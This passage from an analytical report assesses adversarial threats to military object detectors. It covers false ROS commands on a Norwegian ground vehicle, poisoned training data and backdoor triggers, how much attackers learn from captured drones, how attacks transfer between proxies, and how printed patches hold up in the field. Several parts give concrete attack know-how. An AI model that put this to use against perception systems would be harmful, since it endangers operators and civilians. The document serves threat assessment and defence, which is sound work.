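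The APL experiment is weak evidence about the first of these steps. The researchers controlled the training themselves, so they showed that a detector can learn a physical trigger, but not that an outsider could plant one at a defence contractor. They also did not report success rates or the distances at which the trigger worked.

### An insider on a military ground vehicle

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) have attacked a real military vehicle from the inside. *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, by Kaasen, Grov and colleagues, describes the attacks on Tor, a tracked THeMIS vehicle made by Milrem Robotics. FFI had added cameras, a laser scanner and software for autonomous driving. The researchers assumed that the enemy already controlled one component inside the vehicle, perhaps because someone had tampered with it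 in the supply chain before the mission.

Tor has two main computers. One controls the motors and brakes, and only the manufacturer can configure it. The other runs the sensors and the driving software. Programs on the vehicle exchange data through the Robot Operating System. A program publishes messages under a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. A compromised component with permission to publish on a topic can therefore send false commands that look legitimate.

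The team first tried its attacks in a simulator, partly because some of them could break the vehicle. It then repeated a selection on Tor, using a computer connected to the internal network:

- A flood of fake data on the radio connection froze the operator's video on its last frame and cut off the vehicle's status reports. Both returned when the flood ended, though some of these experiments made a restart necessary.
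- False brake messages stopped the vehicle immediately. In the simulator, the component that sends drive commands was unaware of the false messages and kept sending its own.
- False emergency-stop messages also halted the vehicle, until the operator took a specific step to restart it.
- False generator messages made the generator shut down and restart repeatedly. The team ended this test before it could cause damage.
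- A flood of Robot Operating System messages had no effect on control of the vehicle, and the researchers found no obvious reason why.

None of these attacks tampered with the perception model. The team also described, but did not test, an attack on the sensors' clocks that could mislead perception without changing any images. The vehicle combines camera, laser and GPS readings by timestamp, so one wrong clock could give the driving software a false picture of the vehicle's surroundings.

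Kaasen and colleagues then tested whether software could detect such attacks in the vehicle's network traffic. They recorded about 317,000 malicious packets and 18,000 harmless ones, trained a simple classifier on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. It missed fewer than 1% of the malicious packets and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Nearly all traffic on a vehicle in normal service is harmless, so at that rate about one packet in twenty would raise a false alarm. The researchers expected considerably weaker results on more realistic traffic.

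The study starts with a component already compromised, so it doesn't estimate how hard that step is. Tor also ran without the security functions that the newer version of the Robot Operating System offers, because the manufacturer's restrictions prevented the team from turning them on. The researchers believed that these functions would do little against most of their attacks, because a trusted component already holds the necessary keys, but they had not tested this.

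### Why an intruder would bother with pixels

The main argument for dismissing digital attacks, made in the RAND study, is that an intruder could do worse things than edit pixels. The Norwegian tests support this, because the attacker needed no gradient, proxy model or knowledge of the detector to stop Tor or freeze its operator's video.

But the argument assumes that the enemy wants to do as much damage as possible at once. Operators notice a stopped vehicle or a frozen video and start repairs, while a small change to the images may stay hidden for longer. Suppose an intruder can either shut down a surveillance feed for one day, until the operators restore it, or hide 30% of the launchers for 60 days before anyone notices. The defender loses one day's worth of detections in the first case and 18 days' worth in the second. The defender may also take the empty images as proof that an area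 is clear and decide not to send a second aircraft.

An intruder can also be subtle without adversarial pixels. If the intruder can reach the detector's output, deleting the box around a truck before an analyst sees it is simpler and more reliable than altering the image. Altering the pixels makes more sense if the intruder can reach the images but not the output, or expects the defender to run stored images through the model again. A second run would restore the deleted boxes, but altered images could fool the model again. Altered images might also escape a monitor like the Norwegian one, which examined features of the network protocols rather than the content of the images.

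These circumstances are narrow, so for most systems an analyst can treat live pixel editing as a small addition to the ordinary risk of intrusion. The same security measures will reduce both.

The argument does not hold for attacks through the supply chain, because it depends on the attacker already being inside the network and able to choose what to do there. Someone who uploads photographs to a public dataset cannot apply a vehicle's brakes or delete boxes from an analyst's screen, so poisoning the data may be the only attack available. The same is true of someone who publishes a pretrained model and waits for a defence contractor to download it, unless the file also contains hidden code.

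A dishonest engineer at a contractor has more options. Someone who can alter the weights can often alter the ordinary program code too, and malicious code could do more damage. The engineer might still prefer to tamper with the weights, because reviewers can read code and scanners can compare it with known malware, but nobody can tell what a large network will do by reading its weights.

### What the security rules cover

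Military security rules address most of these digital routes, though many of the AI provisions are recent or unfinished. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products among the threats. It recommends that programmes record where data came from, restrict access to training systems, keep audit logs and check the integrity of models. Suppliers must meet the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. But the guide is mostly advice that each organisation can adjust, and it does not apply retroactively to systems already in service. An official can also approve a system with unresolved weaknesses if they document the justification and the remaining risks.

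Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must address model tampering, serialization attacks and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. Congress also required a report on the department's current practices by 31 August 2026.

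A separate provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders a security framework for contractors that covers insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The technology it must protect includes model weights and the data used in development, so the framework should apply to a poisoned dataset as well as a hacked server. Contractors will have to follow it once the department writes it into its procurement rules. The U.S. Congress set a deadline for a progress update but not for finishing the framework, and told the department to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development.

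The department does not appear to have published either the policy or the framework. In August 2026, a Washington Examiner commentary, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the report as still owed to Congress. A broader software instruction took effect on 8 September. According to Executive Gov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, it requires the department to protect the automated systems that build and deliver software, and to assess the trustworthiness of third-party and open-source components. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains that teams must also keep a record of models and significant datasets. This duty concerns AI that helps to write or test software, so it does not obviously extend to a drone's detector.

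Outside checks on contractors have meanwhile weakened. Congress wanted the new framework to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets security levels for defence contractors. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the phase that would have introduced third-party audits from November, after small suppliers complained about the cost, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Contractors must still meet the underlying standards and assess themselves, as The National Law Review explains in *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The scheme mainly protects sensitive information from leaks, so even a full audit might not have revealed whether a supplier's training images were genuine.

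Section 1532 of the same act also bars the department from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. That rules out some pretrained models, but a hostile state can still contribute images to a public dataset hosted elsewhere. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would make large AI suppliers report how they guard against insiders and tampering with model weights. It would apply only to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in relevant contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), so it would not cover a small firm that trains detectors for cheap drones.

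Allied guidance is less specific. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as risks. Later advice from the US National Security Agency and its allies, which TechInformed describes in *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, tells organisations to require an inventory of an AI system's components and gives audit rights as an example of a useful contract term. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI and the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles both call for secure and robust systems, but they are much more general than a check on a particular dataset or file.

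The table shows how the US measures correspond to the ways in.

| Way in | Relevant US measures | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Live images | Access controls, protected transmission, monitoring | An attacker who controls a trusted component |
| Weights and updates | Integrity checks; protection of the systems that build software | Changes made before the developer signs the file |
| Training data | Records of origin; the framework ordered in Section 1513 | Public data of uncertain origin, and a framework not yet public |
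| Backdoor | The measures for weights and training data; the ban in Section 1532 | A trigger that the developer's tests do not include |
| Insider | Restricted access and audit logs; the framework ordered in Section 1513 | Staff who misuse legitimate access, and contractors who assess themselves |

### The three cases

For the surveillance aircraft, an analyst can usually disregard the threat of an outsider altering live video if the link is authenticated and the keys are safe. An insider at the ground station could still alter it, and would have good reason to be subtle because the aircraft may watch the same area for months. But the insider might find it easier to delete detections than to compute adversarial pixels. A backdoor deserves more attention, especially if the developer started from public images or downloaded weights. The analyst should find out who supplied the images or weights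 and whether the developer can still inspect the training data.

The crew of a vehicle targeted by the attack drone has no practical way to change data inside the drone during its last seconds of flight. However, someone on the crew's side could have planted a backdoor earlier and told the crew which marking to display. This would take preparation by a state or a well-organised group, and a good guess about which model the drone's maker would use. The guess is easier when many makers download the same detector. If the maker does not sign its updates, an analyst should also consider whether someone has replaced the model's weights.

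For the ground vehicle, an attack from inside is realistic enough to plan for, particularly where several contractors supply or maintain components. But an enemy with this access who wants the vehicle to stop can send a false brake command, so protecting the internal network should come before hardening the detector against altered pixels. Altered images become more useful if the enemy wants the vehicle to keep driving past an ambush and not warn its operator.

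## What the attacker can learn about the model

An enemy that never breaks into the system can still paint its own trucks, but it needs to know something about the model to compute a pattern that misleads the detector, or else build a proxy close enough for the attack to transfer. White-box and black-box attacks are the two ends of a scale of how much the attacker knows, and most real attackers fall somewhere between them.

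An analyst can place an attacker on this scale by going through what it has:

- The weights. The enemy can compute exact gradients and try each pattern on the real model before printing it.
- The training data. It can train a proxy on the same examples, even if it has to guess the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the network's layers.
- The architecture. It can build a proxy of the right design but has to find and label its own images.
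- Query access. It can submit images, see the answers and discard patterns that fail.
- Only the knowledge that a neural network is in use. It has to guess everything else.

Even the last item helps, because developers tend to settle on similar designs. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an enemy who learns of an image-recognition system can be fairly sure it runs on a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture. That guess is less reliable now that some detectors use transformers, but there are still few likely designs.

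Different attackers of one system will have different items on the list. An intelligence service may hold a stolen copy of a model that a truck crew has never heard of. In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring risks to civilian machine-learning systems, the system's owner chooses one attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and answers a questionnaire with that attacker in mind. The owner rates from zero to one how far the conditions for an attack are met. A military analyst can do the same, but also has to ask whether the people who know about the model can pass a finished pattern to the crew who would paint it.

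### RAND's experiment with partial knowledge

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge about Blue's model helps Red. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten equally common classes such as cars, ships and dogs. Blue's model was a simple convolutional network that classified 73% of clean images correctly. The researchers attacked it with the single-step gradient method, varying what Red knew, and used 10,000 images that the model had not seen for each attack.

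When Red lacked a piece of information, the researchers had it guess wrong. Red also never knew the random starting point of Blue's training, so even a proxy model with the same architecture and training data ended up with different weights from Blue's model.

| What Red has | What Red has to supply | Blue's accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Nothing | 8% | 65 |
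| Training data and architecture | A trained proxy | 10% | 63 |
| Architecture only | Its own images and a trained proxy | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | A guessed architecture and a trained proxy | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | Its own images, a guessed architecture and a trained proxy | 18% | 55 |

With no inside knowledge of the model, Red still did about 85% as much damage as it did with full knowledge. Guessing at random among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so a model reduced to 18% accuracy is of little use. Zhang and colleagues judged that Red could disrupt Blue's operations with either full knowledge or none.

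Secrecy made a bigger difference to Red's workload. Red could start computing attacks at once if it had the weights. Otherwise it had to train a model, and if it also lacked the training data, it had to collect, label and clean thousands of images. The researchers ranked these demands as low, medium and high but did not estimate their cost. The extra cost might be modest for a state that already photographs vehicles from its own aircraft but prohibitive for an irregular group.

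The small differences in the middle of the table mean little. With 10,000 test images, chance can shift a result near 16% by about 0.7 points either way, and training a second proxy from another random start could shift it further. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Blue should worry more about losing its data or its architecture.

Using CIFAR-10 also made Red's task easier than it would be in the field. The researchers suspected that the dataset is so uniform that Red's proxy came out very similar to Blue's model, even when Red used its own images. To check, they blurred the proxy's training images to simulate a different camera. Blue's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. But an enemy's images may differ in more than blur. They may come from another season, height or kind of sensor, and may show the enemy's own vehicles in poses missing from Blue's data.

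Red's error about the architecture was also mild. It is hard to tell how much the two designs differed, because the main text says Red's network had 32 hidden layers and Blue's had 64, while a note says the network had three layers in all. Both were convolutional networks, so the experiment does not show what happens when Red builds a convolutional network and Blue uses a transformer.

The choice of attack may also have narrowed the gap between the white-box and black-box results. A single-step attack uses perfect knowledge of the model crudely, and a stronger method might have pushed the white-box result closer to zero without helping the black-box attacker as much. The tests were also purely digital.

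For these reasons, the percentages should not be applied to a military detector. Zhang and colleagues agree, and recommend that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it uses. They still advise the department to protect weights and training data first. Their results support this advice only modestly, since revealing design details gave Red a minor advantage. The better argument is that keeping the data secret forces the enemy to build a dataset, which is worthwhile if secrecy costs the defender less than the dataset costs the enemy.

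### How well attacks transfer between detectors

The RAND result depends on transfer being easy. Hiding the real model helps the defender little if an attack computed on a proxy works almost as well on the real one, but it helps a great deal if most attacks fail to transfer. Studies of detectors, which are closer to military use than a classifier of tiny photographs, have found both easy transfer and frequent failure.

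In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of YOLO to detect ships in camera images. They trained each version on seven combinations of three public maritime datasets, which produced 42 detectors. They then used each detector as a proxy to attack all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks. The attack, TOG, tried to make the target report ships that were not there. It followed the gradient for ten small steps and changed no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

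They measured the damage in mean average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. The average attack lowered the target's score by about 9% to 11%, depending on which version of YOLO served as proxy. These averages include the few white-box attacks, which were the most damaging.

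Attacks were clearly more effective when the proxy and target shared training data. Those from the two newest versions of YOLO lowered the target's score by nearly 13% when the models had some training images in common. With no shared images, attacks from proxies trained on a single dataset lowered it by only 2% to 7%, so a detector that scores 80 on clean images would still score between about 74 and 78. By comparison, RAND's black-box attack reduced Blue's accuracy by three quarters.

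Manasut and colleagues also found that a proxy trained on all three datasets produced stronger attacks than one trained on a single dataset, but larger training sets gave no such advantage once they excluded images shared by the proxy and target. The benefit seems to have come from having some of the target's own data rather than from having more data. The version of YOLO used as the proxy also made no significant difference when the proxy and target shared no images. Because that comparison only tested which design makes the best proxy, it does not show whether an enemy gains by matching the target's design.

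The researchers call their attacker completely black-box, but it assumes that the defender uses a popular detector and some public images, which makes it grey-box. Even so, it did little damage when its guess about the images was wrong. The study tested one attack on one family of detectors, and only digitally. Because it concerns false ships, it is weaker evidence about hiding real ones.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a much stronger result. The researchers used two detectors of different designs, Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, to compute camouflage for vehicles, then tested it on detectors they had not used to compute it. The camouflage cut those detectors' average precision by at least 47.1% on both everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and aerial images from the LINZ dataset.

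The maritime attack spread a faint disturbance over the picture, while the camouflage could change the vehicle's whole appearance. A large visible change may disturb features that many detectors rely on, whereas a faint one may depend on a quirk of the proxy. A military attacker who owns the truck is closer to the situation in the camouflage study. However, that study mainly tested transfer between different architectures, and an army's detector will probably have been trained on different images as well.

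An attacker can also improve its chances by using several proxies at once. Instead of maximising the loss of one model, it looks for the change that raises the average loss of *K* models:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_k, x+\delta, y)$$

A change that fools only one proxy contributes little to this average, so the search favours weaknesses the proxies share. If the enemy's detector has the same weakness, the attack transfers to it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of driving detectors, describes averaging over proxies as an established way to make patches transfer, and mentions a newer method that gets strong results from a single proxy.

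The same paper notes that transferable patches, which researchers usually compute on collections of low-resolution images, tend to perform poorly in high-resolution road scenes. To attack a ground vehicle's perception, an enemy therefore needs to know something about the camera as well as the network. It may be able to read the camera's model number off a wreck, which is easier than recovering the network's weights.

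There is less evidence for aircraft. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls overhead detection a relatively underexplored target. The maritime, camouflage and driving results all come from civilian images, so an analyst who wants a transfer rate for a military sensor will have to measure it.

### Captured drones

An enemy can also learn from the weapons it captures. Several public accounts from the war in Ukraine describe AI-equipped drones recovered from the ground. In these cases, Russia owns the perception system and Ukraine is the potential attacker.

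In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined a new version of the Shahed-136 long-range attack drone, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the examiners found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robotics and video processing. The article describes what such a computer makes possible, including comparing camera images with stored models to pick a target, but it does not mention the examiners recovering a model.

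A New York Times investigation of August 2026 covered drones that Russia had tested around Zaporizhzhia, one of which killed three civilians on 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that researchers found unencrypted data on a recovered computer, including images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object the system was trained to recognise and attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the computers came from both the 6 July attack and test drones recovered intact, and that none used encryption.

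The evidence for the hardware is strong. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two guidance systems whose computers were damaged but recognisable. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. The account of what was stored on them comes from Ukrainian investigators, whose country is a party to the war. Neither the investigators nor the outlets say that anyone copied or ran the trained model.

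These are separate achievements, and each gives the captor something different:

| What the captor recovers | What it can then do | Claimed publicly in these cases? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | Identify the chip and estimate how large a model it can run | Yes, in June 2025 and August 2026 |
| Readable files | Learn which objects the drone looks for and which terrain it expects | Yes, in August 2026 |
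| The weights | Study the model and perhaps compute gradients | No |
| A working copy | Test any number of patterns on the real model | No |

The gap between the second and third rows may be smaller than the public record suggests. Ukrainian officials said that the drones in the July attack gave off no radio signals. A drone that picks its target without a radio link has to carry the weights on board, and if the storage is unencrypted, an examiner with an undamaged module could probably copy them. Investigators who had done so would have good reason to keep quiet, so a Russian analyst would be unwise to take the lack of an announcement as reassurance.

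Running the copy takes more work. Developers often convert a network into a compact form for one type of chip, and the software around it crops, resizes and adjusts each image first. If the captor gets these steps wrong, the copy's outputs will differ from the drone's. The captor can check for this by running the copy on recorded flights, if it has any. Hardware is not an obstacle, because versions of the same computer start at $249. Once the copy was running, the captor could query it as often as it liked, even without computing gradients.

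A recovered model also goes out of date. Suppose the maker issues new weights every eight weeks, and the enemy needs three weeks to recover and copy a model, two to compute a pattern and two to repaint its trucks. The enemy then has one week of true white-box knowledge before it has to rely on the pattern transferring to the new version. The pattern may transfer well, since an update usually keeps the design and most of the training images. In RAND's experiment, a proxy with the same data and architecture was nearly as useful to Red as the weights.

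### Public detectors, observation and queries

An attacker who captures a weapon but finds no model weights may still recognise a familiar design. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin computer in four families of Russian weapons, although Mint notes that for one of them, the S-71M missile, military intelligence says only that the computer may have guided it. Shared hardware makes shared software plausible but doesn't prove it, and the accounts don't name a detector.

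An attacker can also learn about the model from its list of targets. The July drone reportedly looked for propane tanks, which are not a category in COCO, the image dataset on which developers commonly train public detectors. The drone's makers probably took a public detector and trained it further on their own pictures. If so, an attacker who used the public version as a proxy would lack those pictures, and the maritime results suggest that this could make the attack much less effective.

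An enemy can also watch what the system attacks. This can reveal broad preferences, for instance that drones attack fuel tanks and ignore parked cars. It is a poor guide to finer details, because an observer sees only the result and not the several causes behind it. On 6 July human operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station and the software chose the final aim point, but the drone hit an apartment building on the way. Someone who knew only where it exploded might have wrongly concluded that it was targeting apartment buildings.

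Testing a pattern this way is slow and dangerous. Suppose drones hit 70% of plain trucks and would hit only 40% of trucks with a certain panel on the roof. To have a good chance of telling this difference from luck, the enemy needs to see about 40 attacks on each kind of truck. A laboratory with a working copy of the model could make the comparison in seconds. Surveillance aircraft are no easier to learn from, because the enemy can't see what they have detected. If artillery fire arrives an hour later, the enemy can't tell whether the detector, an analyst or an informer found the truck.

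Simple measures can require very little knowledge of the model. According to Tom's Hardware, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They needed to know that drones look for the tanks, but they didn't need to know anything about the network. The report gives no evidence of how well the sheeting works.

An attacker can copy a model through queries only if an interface returns the model's outputs. *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, which researchers from Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented at a NATO-organised conference in May 2026, warns that an enemy can use such a copy to prepare attacks offline, unseen by the defender. The danger is real for a detector that runs as a service on a shared military network, where many users and machines submit images, but it hardly arises for a drone in flight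 because the drone doesn't respond to queries.

### Encryption and anti-tamper protection

Encrypting a drone's stored model weights stops a captor from reading them off a memory chip, but the drone needs the key to run the model, so the protection depends on where the key is stored. Designers can keep the key in a component built to resist inspection. They can also have it loaded shortly before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails, so that a wreck holds only the encrypted file.

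Anti-tamper measures make it harder for an attacker to extract the model from a captured drone. A sealed case may show that someone has opened it, a sensor may trigger the deletion of keys, and the computer may block startup if someone has changed its software. These measures can delay an attacker but can't guarantee that the model stays secret, because its weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine while it is running, and a well-equipped laboratory can spend months examining the drone. The protection also adds weight, expense and maintenance, and a fault in it may disable a working drone or stop its owners from investigating a crash.

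Numbers count against the defender here. If all drones carry the same weights, the enemy needs only one readable copy. Let *c* be the chance that it recovers a given drone in readable condition. After *n* flights, the chance that it has at least one copy is

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

if the recoveries are independent. With *c* at 1%, the chance is 18% after 20 flights and 95% after 300. Encryption that cuts *c* to 0.1% brings the second figure down to about 26%. A maker of cheap drones that fly by the thousand should therefore expect to lose the model sooner or later. It can plan to replace the weights and test them against an attacker who has them.

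How much to spend on keeping a model's weights secret depends on how well attacks transfer to it from other models. If a black-box attack does 85% of the damage of a white-box attack, as in RAND's experiment, secrecy prevents little. If attacks built on a proxy barely affect the real detector, as in the maritime study with separate training data, both secrecy and the hardware that protects it are valuable. A developer can measure transfer by attacking its own model from proxies with different data and designs before buying that protection.

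### What the enemy is likely to know in the three cases

For the surveillance aircraft, the enemy's knowledge is probably closest to black-box. If the detector runs at the ground station, an enemy who shoots down the aircraft can recover a camera but no model. Few such aircraft fly, and the enemy cannot see what they have detected. The enemy can assume that a neural network searches the images, guess at a common design, and train a proxy on overhead pictures of its own vehicles. An analyst should rate the enemy's knowledge closer to white-box if the developer started from a public detector, the model runs on board, or there are signs that someone has broken into the ground network or the contractor's.

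The attack drone calls for the most pessimistic assumption about what the enemy knows. The enemy routinely recovers failed and downed drones, and the Zaporizhzhia modules show that some makers leave the storage unprotected. It is reasonable to start by assuming grey-box knowledge, meaning that the enemy knows the computer, the camera and the target list, and has a good guess at the detector. Where the weights are unencrypted and rarely change, the analyst should assume white-box knowledge. These assumptions apply to the enemy's laboratories. A truck crew has only the pattern that the laboratory has sent, which may have been made for an earlier version of the drone.

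The ground vehicle lies between these two. It moves slowly near the enemy, and a vehicle stopped on a track is easier to capture intact than a crashed aircraft. But there are fewer ground vehicles than cheap drones, and their owners can afford better protection than a cheap drone's maker can. Buying the same commercial chassis may not help the enemy much, since an army may have added the driving software itself, as FFI did with Tor. Before capturing a vehicle, the enemy probably knows the type of camera and can guess that the detector resembles those in civilian cars. It can therefore start from published attacks, though patches computed on low-resolution images may do poorly against the vehicle's cameras.

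## Whether a physical pattern still works when a sensor sees it

Even if an enemy has a copy of the detector and a pattern that defeats it on a computer screen, the pattern may fail on a real truck. The enemy has to print or paint it and cannot choose the angle or distance from which a camera films it, and all of this changes how the pattern appears in the image. Two teams tested printed patches with real cars filmed from above. One found that its patches failed, and the other found that its patches sharply lowered the detector's scores.

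### What changes between the computer and the camera

A screen can show more colours than a printer can print. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the loss by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing the scan with the intended colours. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid on average.

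Restricting a patch to the duller colours a printer can reproduce did not always weaken the attack. The researchers computed two kinds of patch with identical settings, one limited to their printer's colours and the other to an evenly spaced set of digital colours. They pasted both into simulated aerial images and tested them on eleven models. The printable patch did better against three of six segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as "vehicle" or "road". It did worse against a segmentation model that takes text prompts, and against two of the four detectors. A defender therefore can't rely on the printer's limits for protection. An attacker who ignores those limits has a separate problem, because the colours shift when the patch is printed.

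A patch also needs a surface, and no single flat sheet can stretch across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, as a computed pattern might. Shrestha and colleagues therefore allowed only patches that fit on one flat upper panel. Cloth can cover more of the vehicle, but it folds and flaps.

A square panel lying flat looks square from directly overhead. As the camera moves away from the vertical, the panel's apparent depth shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to half at 60 degrees and about a third at 70. The details in the pattern shrink with it.

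Light and dirt further change how the pattern looks. During RAND's drone flights over the California desert, the sun glared off the Jeep, dust rose from its wheels and trees hid parts of it. Movement blurs the image, and video compression discards fine detail. A thermal camera records heat rather than colour, so a pattern that exists only in the ink may not appear in its images.

### How much detail reaches the sensor

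Resolution is the easiest of these losses to calculate. Shrestha and colleagues use the relation

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of cells along one side of the pattern, *s* is the length of that side in metres, and *g* is the width in metres of the ground that one image pixel covers. The result, *ρ*, is the number of pattern cells that fall along one side of a pixel.

Take a pattern of 256 by 256 cells printed on a sheet 2 metres wide. Each cell is about 8 millimetres across. If each pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground, then

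$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2$$

The computer worked with a patch 256 cells across, but the detector receives an image of it only about 36 pixels across. Each pixel therefore covers about 7 cells along each side, or about 51 in total. The sensor records one colour for all of them, roughly their average, so stripes narrower than about 7 cells blend together.

For a camera looking straight down, *g* is the distance divided by the focal length in pixels. The simulated camera in the study has a wide lens and an image 1,280 pixels across, similar to the camera on a common civilian drone. The table applies this formula to that camera and the same 2-metre pattern.

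| Distance | Ground per pixel | Pattern cells along one side of a pixel | Pixels across the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.028 m | 3.6 | 71 |
| 40 m | 0.056 m | 7.2 | 36 |
| 60 m | 0.084 m | 11 | 24 |
| 120 m | 0.17 m | 22 | 12 |
| 1,000 m | 1.4 m | 180 | 1.4 |

A lens with ten times the focal length would give the same figures at ten times the distance. An analyst should therefore check how much ground each pixel covers as well as how far away the aircraft is.

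In the simulation, the attack weakened quickly with height. The researchers tested the printable patch on one of the segmentation models, of which they had full knowledge. Seen from almost directly overhead, the patch succeeded in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres, 7% at 40 to 50 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Success varied less with the time of day, from 11% to 17%.

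These figures come from three vehicles. The researchers also computed the patch using only near-vertical views, so part of the decline with angle may reflect that choice rather than a physical limit. The decline with height is easier to explain, because a higher camera loses detail that no computation can restore.

An attacker can use larger cells that the sensor can still make out from far away, but this leaves fewer patterns to choose from. Shrestha and colleagues compared a 1.2-metre patch in which the computer could set every cell freely with one that obeyed all their constraints on detail, colour and appearance. The number of values the computer could set fell from 196,608 to 378, and the attack's success rate against the same model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

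This arithmetic applies to patterns seen by cameras. On radar, a corner reflector, made of metal plates set at right angles, appears as a bright spot without fine detail. Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflections to radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32% when the reflections were on the vehicles, but did not change when they were at random places in the scene. Retraining the detector on such images brought its precision back to 56%. The researchers also note that bright spots attract attention, so the reflectors might draw a second sensor to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

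### Computing a pattern for many views

An attacker who doesn't know how the truck will appear on camera can try to design a pattern that works under many conditions. The usual method, called expectation over transformation, is the averaging that Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. At each of thousands of steps, the computer pastes the pattern into an image at a random angle, size and brightness, then adjusts the pattern slightly to make it work better.

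A pattern that works from many views usually works less well from each one. Suppose one pattern fools a detector every time from one angle and 5% of the time from nine others, while another succeeds 40% of the time from all ten. The first averages 14.5% and the second 40%, so a method that maximizes average success selects the second, even though the first looks more impressive in a single photograph.

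Shrestha and colleagues measured this drop in effectiveness on 24 simulated images. When they computed a separate patch for each image, every attack succeeded, and the model lost 47% of the vehicle's visible pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58% of the images, and the model lost only 6.5% of those pixels. With the printing constraints, the single patch succeeded in 42% of the images, and the model lost 3%. The single-patch results are the relevant ones for a crew that prints one sheet and drives off. When a research paper shows a small patch hiding a whole vehicle, the patch may have been computed for that one image.

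The average also covers only the views that the attacker includes, and adding more views does not always help. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed some patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and autumn leaves. In digital tests, these patches did worse than patches computed without weather, even on images with weather effects. Requiring a pattern to work in fog may rule out features that would have worked in clear air.

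### RAND's flights over a Jeep

RAND's researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Printed patches were sometimes on the Jeep and sometimes on the ground along its route. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper by much the same team, describes what appear to be the same flights in more detail.

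The team first tested the patches digitally on three detectors, each trained further on a different set of overhead images. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1 for the larger of two patch sizes.

| Further training images | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| xView (satellite) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COWC (aircraft) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Humvee (low-flying drone) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

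Zhang and colleagues summarise the digital results as cutting detection to nearly zero. The score did fall that far, but the Humvee detector still found most of the vehicles. Its average recall, the share of real vehicles that appear anywhere in its list of boxes, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch created many false boxes, which lowered the score even where the detector still had a box around the vehicle. The xView detector performed so poorly before the attack that its score had little room to fall.

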